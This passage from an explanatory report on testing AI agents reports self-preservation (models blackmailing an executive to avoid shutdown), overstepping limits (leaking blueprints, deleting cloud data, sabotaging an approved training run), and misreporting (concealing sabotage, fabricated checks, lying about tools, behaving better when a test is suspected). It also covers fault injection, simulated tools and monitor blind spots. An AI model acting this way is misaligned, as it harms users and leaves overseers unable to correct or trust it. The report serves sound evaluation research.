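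The hospital could also test its monitors on these runs. The escalation rule would have to flag the 12 unscripted mistakes without flagging any of the other 38 runs. The agent might also do something the hospital had not thought of, such as alerting the wrong ward.

Testers differ in how much of the setting they invent. Some break a single tool, while others have a language model simulate all the tools or make up an entire workplace.

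### Breaking a tool on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error into a run to see how the system or its monitor responds. The boundary between an agent and its tools is a convenient place to do this, because software there can alter a tool's reply without changing either the agent or the tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built such an injector for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, the injector goes through four stages:

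1. It reads the tool's name and the details of the call.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault, and which one, using a list of weighted fault types and a repeatable random sequence.
3. It alters the tool's reply, delays it, withholds it or returns an error message.
4. It logs what it did.

With the household assistant, the injector could change "busy" to "free" in the calendar's reply, or withhold the reply. The tester can then see from the log which steps were faulty, without relying on a monitor.

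Iannillo and colleagues ran agents on 25 tasks with and without faults, using two models and three agent frameworks, and had another language model grade the results. With faults, 88 to 97 percent of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. But the average score for fulfilling the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so the agents usually gave a worse answer instead of stopping. In 27 runs the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools, and in 17 of these it called no tools, so the faults could not affect it. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools.

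The injector also needs a mix of faults. Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on 57,240 public discussion threads about tools for the protocol, which yielded 13,824 usable failure reports. This is better than guessing, but they state that the mix reflects reported failures, not operational failure rates. People are more likely to report a tool that always breaks than one that fails for a few seconds. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults the injector produced were temporary or intermittent, so the study provides little evidence about brief outages that an agent could survive by retrying.

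To show that a fault caused a failure, a tester needs a fault-free run for comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, matched each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input, using the same model at its least random setting. The comparison still has some noise. When they delayed a message between two agents by about 15 seconds, the step took from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the fault-free run, because the receiving agent's work varied. Their benchmark has 25 runs for each of ten faults. These equal numbers make the faults easy to compare but do not reflect how often each occurs in real services.

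Broken tools may also be a minor cause of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs to their origins and finds that only two began in the external environment. In 42 percent, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26 percent it fabricated something, such as a check it had never performed. These runs involved no human users, and a service with unreliable tools might have more external failures. Still, an agent could handle every injected outage and often fail through its own errors.

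### Tools played by a language model

Fault injection requires working tools, and building a test copy of a bank's or hospital's systems can take a lot of work. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which avoids this work by simulating the tools with a second language model. The tester writes only a task and a description of each tool. When the agent calls a tool, the second model uses the description and the earlier calls to write a plausible reply, and the agent carries on as if the reply were real. Another model then reads the whole run and judges whether the agent did anything risky. In an adversarial version, the model simulating the tools also steers the situation towards likely failures.

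Ruan and colleagues tested agents on 144 cases involving 36 high-stakes sets of tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 percent of cases, as scored by the judging model. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures flagged by the system would be valid failures in the real world. The rest could come from an unrealistic reply or a wrong verdict.

Multiplying these two figures would not give a corrected failure rate, because checking flagged failures does not find those the judging model missed, and Ruan and colleagues chose the cases for their risk, not their frequency. The human check is still valuable because it addresses whether such a failure could happen, which a constructed trace leaves the reader to guess.

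The agents of 2023 are out of date, but researchers still use the method, as Williams and colleagues did in their agent experiments. The model that simulates the tools has to keep the invented world consistent. If it shows 3 p.m. as free and later lists a meeting then that nobody added, the resulting double booking is an error in the test, not the assistant.

### Invented workplaces

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It placed 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails reveal that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to shut Alex down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail Kyle. In another scenario, the agent could leak confidential blueprints to a competitor.

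The researchers varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. A model could face either or both. They ran each model 100 times per condition. The table gives the percentage of harmful runs for five of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
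|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked information, in a single run. This is good evidence that the motives caused the behaviour in these scenarios. A constructed trace could not have provided this evidence, because its author would have decided how the agent behaved both with and without the motives. The same design can test a remedy. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

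The rates are much harder to interpret. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 96 harmful runs out of 100 is 90 to 98 percent, but it applies only to that prompt. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. It also closed off other options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. A short addition to the standard prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from 0 to 12 percent.

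Anthropic did not present these figures as predictions. It said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments and considered the exact scenarios possible but unlikely.

At least one similar real incident has happened since then. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. This incident shows that an agent can try to coerce someone outside a simulation, but it does not make the 96 percent figure a better estimate of how often this happens.

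Lynch and colleagues also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, citing *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) among other sources. This progress is welcome, but a developer that knows the test scenarios may improve its models' behavior more in those scenarios than in ones nobody has written yet.

For this reason, Lynch and colleagues looked for new scenarios. In one, an agent objects to an AI training experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of those. In one case, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and none of the other ten models concealed any.

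The researchers warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 independent runs could still do so up to 14 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. The search was also more likely to find failures in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers developed this scenario mainly against those two models. Another model might have a low rate only because nobody looked for a version of the scenario in which it would fail.

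### How closely injected failures resemble organic ones

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) compares agents' results on injected faults with their results on real incidents. The agents diagnose faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into figures such as daily revenue. To inject a fault, the researchers break a working pipeline in a known way, for example by renaming a column, and run it again to produce a wrong figure for the agent to explain. The agent fails if it blames the wrong part of the pipeline. The researchers took the real incidents from public records and kept those they could reproduce.

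| Comparison | Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 real incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

In both comparisons, the models ranked in the same order on injected faults as on real incidents. With only three models, a random order would match one time in six, so each comparison is weak evidence by itself. The second comparison is also less well matched, because its injected faults came from a wider range of pipelines than its real incidents.

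The types of fault were completely different in the first comparison. Kwok and colleagues measured this with the total-variation distance. If $p_i$ is the share of injected faults that are of type $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of real incidents of that type, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The measure is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no type in common, and here it was 1.0. Almost all the real incidents were cases of misspecified logic, in which a query runs without error but does not compute what the analyst wanted.

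Ten incidents are too few to show that the injected types never occur in practice. If those types made up 26 percent of all real incidents, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. The distance between the two mixes also depends on how finely the researchers divided the types. If they had put wrong joins and misspecified logic into one broad class of query errors, the mixes would have overlapped.

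*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of failures in teams of agents, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers started with successful runs and had a language model tamper with them by changing what an agent read or replacing what it wrote. They kept the 9,533 runs that then failed. To check realism, they compared a sample of these with two research collections of naturally occurring failures, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

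They found the synthetic and organic failures hard to separate. The silhouette score compares a text's average distance $a$ from its own group with its average distance $b$ from the other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average score was 0.11. The centre of the synthetic group was 0.521 from the centre of one organic collection and 0.398 from the other, while the two organic collections were 0.490 apart.

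These findings are compatible with those of Kwok and colleagues because synthetic logs can resemble organic ones in wording and preserve the ranking of models, yet still misrepresent how often each type of fault occurs. Suppose a tester injects outdated calendars into half of the household assistant's runs and booking errors into the other half, but most organic failures come from misread requests. All the logs would contain similar language about dates and appointments, so an embedding model might not separate them. A better model might also do better on every kind of problem, which would preserve the ranking even though the tester's mix of faults didn't match the organic one.

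In the dataset that Kong and colleagues built, each of 14 error types makes up between 6 and 9 percent of the injected errors. They took the types from an earlier study of failures that occurred naturally, so the types are realistic, but the nearly even spread comes from their procedure. They value the even spread because it keeps a model trained on the data from favouring one type.

Kong and colleagues' training results also show that overlap between synthetic and organic text guarantees little. They trained a model to identify which agent in a team had caused a failure, and scored it out of 100 with a measure that penalises both missing a responsible agent and blaming the wrong one. Training on synthetic failures raised its score from 36 to 77 on other synthetic failures, but only from 50 to 51 on organic ones. It improved more at naming the type of error in organic failures, from 2 to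 10. With longer training, results on synthetic failures kept rising while those on organic failures fell, and they suspect that the model was learning the style of the synthetic data. The two kinds of text therefore probably differ in ways that the silhouette score did not detect.

### Datasets that mix injected and natural failures

Some datasets include organic failures alongside injected ones. One is AFTraj-2K, on which Dubey's monitor caught so few failures. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it from about 2,300 runs by teams of agents on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

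To inject a failure, the researchers take a successful run and replace one step with a faulty one, using a method developed for an earlier dataset, *AgenTracer* (2025). In the version for tasks with tools, the agents then continue from the faulty step, so their reaction to the invented error is real. If the agents recover and complete the task, the researchers discard the run.

For organic failures, nobody knows in advance which step went wrong. Several calls to a language model each propose a step as the source of the failure, and further calls check whether the error at that step exists, is substantial, decided the outcome and was the earliest to do so. A proposal is accepted only if it meets all four criteria in more than half of the checks.

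*AgentTrace* (2026) is closer to a set of constructed traces. A program builds each of its 550 scenarios from a template, inserts a bug and writes the bug's later consequences. The researchers placed 60 percent of the bugs in the second or third step and made 30 percent of them logic errors. A diagnostic tool that favoured early steps would have an advantage on this test but might lose it on real failures.

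Quality checks such as AgentDoG's can remove incomplete or mislabelled examples from such datasets. Kong and colleagues had three experts classify the errors in 100 trajectories, and the experts agreed with the automatic labels almost as well as with one another. But a complete, correctly labelled trajectory can still describe something no agent would do. Checking examples individually also can't show whether the dataset contains too many of one kind.

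Some checks make the data less like real use. Discarding runs in which the agents recover removes evidence of how often an error leads to failure. In one of the systems that Kong and colleagues tested, only 34 percent of planned injections made the run fail, and the dataset leaves out the rest. A reader who saw only the dataset might think every such error makes the run fail.

AFTraj-2K's filter for safe runs has a similar effect. It rejects a successful run if any tool call was invalid or if a language model finds a step that strays from the task. This gives clean examples for training, but in deployment many successful runs will include a failed call and a retry. A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on the filtered runs may therefore raise many more on ordinary ones, even if the agent and the monitor's threshold stay the same.

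The checks on organic failures have a different weakness, since the language models used as judges may miss the same errors. If every judge misses a subtle arithmetic error, the majority vote will not find it, and such failures will be left out or labelled at the wrong step.

### Which results carry over to real use

A failure in an executed episode shows that the agent can fail in the situation tested. The result also applies in service if the situation can arise there and the test reproduced everything that mattered about it. Comparing the episode with a control run can also show what caused the failure, under the same conditions.

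A ranking carries over for certain if one agent is at least as good as the other in every situation. If $I_A(x) \leq I_B(x)$ for all $x$, then

$$\sum_x I_A(x)\,Op(x) \leq \sum_x I_B(x)\,Op(x)$$

whatever the operational profile is. Otherwise the order can reverse. Suppose agent A fails on 10 percent of cases with stale data and 2 percent of cases with fresh data, while agent B fails on 30 percent and 1 percent. In a test suite split equally between the two, A looks much better, with a failure rate of 6 percent against 15.5 percent. If stale data occur in only one real case in 1,000, A fails about twice as often as B.

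Real results contain such reversals. In the blackmail scenario with both motives, Claude Opus 4 behaved far worse than Qwen3-235B, but Qwen leaked the blueprints more often. In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better overall than Gemini 3.5 Flash. But when the fault was a renamed column, it reached a correct diagnosis backed by enough evidence in only 8 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for Gemini. A difference that small could be due to chance, but a company whose pipelines break mainly because of renamed columns should not rely on the overall ranking.

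Failure rates carry over much less well. From injected faults to real incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 69 to 97 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 41 to 5 percent, so no single correction would have worked for both. Reweighting by fault type would not help either if the injected and real faults had no types in common.

Even a test with the right mix of situations can accurately measure how often an agent will misbehave in service only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 percent of those it classified as evaluations.

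## Estimating failure rates by replaying real traffic

Replaying real traffic can supply both parts of a failure rate, $I(x)$ and $Op(x)$, because the situations come from users and a random sample keeps them in their real proportions. It also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the clearest test so far of whether such replays predict real failure rates. They simulated the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. Many forecasts were close, but those for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

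### From logged conversation to checked forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
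5. After release, they apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the share of flagged replies when model $X$ answers messages that users sent to model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the share when $X$ is in service. The method uses $r(X \to Y)$ to predict $r(X)$. The sampled messages follow $Op(x)$ as it was for the old model, $Y$, so the forecast assumes that users will keep asking for the same things.

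The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If an old household assistant always asked its owner to confirm a booking, the replayed conversations would contain those confirmations, so a hastier new assistant would look more careful than it is. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

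The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly cover deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

They measured the error of a forecast as a factor:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

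A forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 1.5 if the true figure is 10, as is a forecast of 10 if the true figure is 15.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the three releases. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

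| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most useful in forecasting lying about tools. The rate tripled between the two models, and a developer with the forecast would have known about the increase before release. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior happened 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

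They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

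A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests of disallowed content predicted this. The usual tests use deliberately difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for the difficult prompts.

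The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model produced disallowed content in the difficult-prompt test, so the test gave no prediction of the direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16.

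### The comparison with last time's rate

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in service, the researchers registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the outcome. If the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ real replies, the penalty was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

The penalty is severe when a forecast is close to zero and the misbehaviour then occurs often. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To test whether it was better overall, the researchers took the difference in penalty for each category and reversed the signs in every possible combination. In 66 percent of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it actually had ($p = 0.66$), so the data do not support the prediction.

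That result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation's large win on lying about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With only 20 categories, the test could miss a real but modest advantage.

Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts before release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts in April, still without having seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors.

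| Forecasts | $p$ against the previous rate | $p$ against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts made before the release could have informed it, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous rate look like a poor predictor. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

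The improved software made at least one forecast less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534 percent of replies would not violate the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because of its other safeguards. The rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000, and the revised forecast of 36.5 was further from it than the original.

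Williams and colleagues partly defend the simulation. It was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can tell before release which categories will change, and using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly where the change was large.

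The cases where the simulation predicted a large change are more informative. By the published figures, its forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories. In four of them, the forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the old rate was. By that count, a developer who trusted all eight forecasts would have done no better than one who assumed the old rates still held.

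Comparing two simulations may be a better way to use the method. When GPT-5.2 answered its own users' messages again, the simulation gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, but the real figure was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar factor. Comparing the simulations removes an error that affects both equally, and OpenAI predicts changes this way in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

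### Unfaithful environments and shifting traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service or because users' messages have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own period in service as well as GPT-5.2's:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

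The first fraction after the equals sign compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new messages, so it measures the effect of the shift in traffic. The last fraction compares simulated and real replies to messages from the same period, so it measures the effect of simulating the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can improve its simulator but has little control over what users ask.

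The estimate still depends on which traffic is replayed. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, but the variation suggests that a forecaster should use the most recent conversations available.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its simulations of GPT-5.5 came within a median factor of 1.2 of the real rates for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the environment error, because GPT-5.5 was answering its own users' messages. OpenAI could not complete the last of the five steps for that release, a fair check of the forecasts it had made beforehand, because it had since improved the simulation software and changed it too much.

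### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

The audit has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it with the audit when they later simulated that model's release. They already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that an audit would detect a new behaviour.

An audit of 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The estimate of how common a new kind could be and still escape the audit assumes that it would find any kind that occurs at least 10 times in those conversations, and that there are at most 10 new kinds to find. A kind with a rate of about 0.003 percent would occur 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. With 10 such kinds, the chance of missing any is 5 percent. The arithmetic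 is sound, but nobody has shown that the audit finds everything that occurs at least 10 times.

### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete episodes to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

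| Source of the episodes | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector classed 98.9 to 100 percent of the episodes in each group of conventional tests as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

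These percentages measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it noticed the test while working or behaved differently as a result. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about oversight during the mathematics problems, though the detector identified nearly all of them as tests. Even a model that recognises a mathematics exam has no obvious reason to change its answer.

Tests of honesty and obedience are different, because a model that expects a grader may behave better than it otherwise would. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues' monitors also judged that metagaming affected the model's decisions far more in alignment tests than in real or simulated use. The monitors based that judgement on the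 model's written reasoning, which may not reveal the true cause of a decision. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Replay removes most of the clues that a conversation is simulated, which eliminates one reason to distrust the results, but the forecast can still be wrong. The same method that made simulated conversations look real to GPT-5.2 underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

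The match between simulated and real use may not hold for every model either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of episodes, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is not exact because several models produced it, and Astra may mention tests more often in real use too. Still, Astra's rate in the replay was more than ten times the rate in the original traffic, whereas GPT-5.2 showed a near-match in chat.

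### Agents that use tools

A coding agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent, drawn from those for which they could recover the full state of the code.

They then gave the model playing the tools extra help:

- the original episode, so that an identical tool call could receive an identical reply
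- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated continuations of the same episode and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

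This is a large improvement, but it was measured with one judge, GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect differences it missed. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuation won 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for Astra. A continuation can also look realistic and still contain the wrong amount of misbehaviour, so the researchers compared rates of misbehaviour as well. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in the simulator, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real records, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the error bars.

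Forecasts for agents have been checked less than forecasts for chat. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of roughly the predicted size when it monitored employees' use of the new model.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra, the new model, and GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063 percent) for Astra and 73 (0.135 percent) for Sol. The 95 percent Wilson intervals are 0.045 to 0.088 percent for Astra and 0.107 to 0.169 percent for Sol. They do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if the tasks are independent.

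The difference might instead reflect evaluation awareness, with Astra behaving well because it suspected a test. To check this, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, slightly more than the 53 percent reduction over all tasks. This makes evaluation awareness a less likely explanation, but Astra could have suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about use by its own staff, whose tasks differ from those of outside customers.

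### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. It also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing. This is useful for conversations at least two years old, but too weak to settle a close comparison.

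Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what they had finished, as for the rest. This is unsurprising, because two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3 percent are a single greeting. WildChat is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a coding agent will behave.

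Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

A public collection of user prompts allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

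Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as making things up or complying too readily. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but it could share that bias.

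### What replay cannot measure

Replay requires logs from an earlier system with users. A hospital introducing its first post-operative agent has no such logs, and the messages patients once sent to nurses may differ from what they would send to an agent. A company with years of logs can use only those its privacy rules allow. If the logs are private, outsiders also have to trust the company's account of both the forecast and the outcome.

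The estimated rates depend on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000, it adds 5 cases per 100,000, which is about the measured rate at which GPT-5.4 reinforced users' delusions. Checking the forecast after release would not expose this error, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release, and it can make the same mistake in both.

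To detect deceptive behaviour, the grader also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because the grader misses more deception.

The method cannot measure rare failures at its present scale. OpenAI says the lower limit is one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a service with a hundred million conversations a week would see ten a week. Importance sampling could help, but it would still find only failures that can occur when old conversations are replayed. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, few of the old conversations will contain requests for it.

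## What synthetic evidence can support in a safety case

A hospital introducing its first agent must argue that the agent is acceptably safe, but it has no earlier traffic to replay and may have only constructed traces and simulated runs to start from. How far these help depends on the claim. Mirto and colleagues use their medical trace to develop the claim that the agent issues medication advice only on data no more than 60 minutes old.

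### The chain behind one claim

Mirto and colleagues connect the claim to the hazard behind it through a chain of documents and records, so a reviewer can trace each link back to the one before. The table's first two columns follow their chain, and the third shows what a constructed trace can add at each link.

| Link | For the medication claim | What a constructed trace can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent gives advice based on outdated clinical data | An account of how this could happen |
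| Requirement | Medication advice uses data no more than 60 minutes old | A way to find gaps in the wording |
| Test scenario | The patient's chart contains an old panel | A first draft of the test |
| Observed trajectory | The agent's actual steps, with the time of each piece of data | Nothing |
| Monitor | A check compares the data's age with the limit | A design, but no evidence that it works |
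| Intervention | The check blocks the advice until a new panel arrives, and the log records this | A design, but no evidence that it works |
| Claim | The agent issues medication advice only on data within the limit | A possible counterexample, but no support |

A trace is most useful in the first three links. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00, the laboratory files the result at 9:50 and the agent gives advice at 10:20. The result is then 30 minutes old counting from the filing, or 80 minutes old counting from the blood draw. Mirto and colleagues count from the source's timestamp, which could record either time. The hazard concerns changes in the patient's body, so the hospital should count from the blood draw, and it can settle this before anyone runs an agent.

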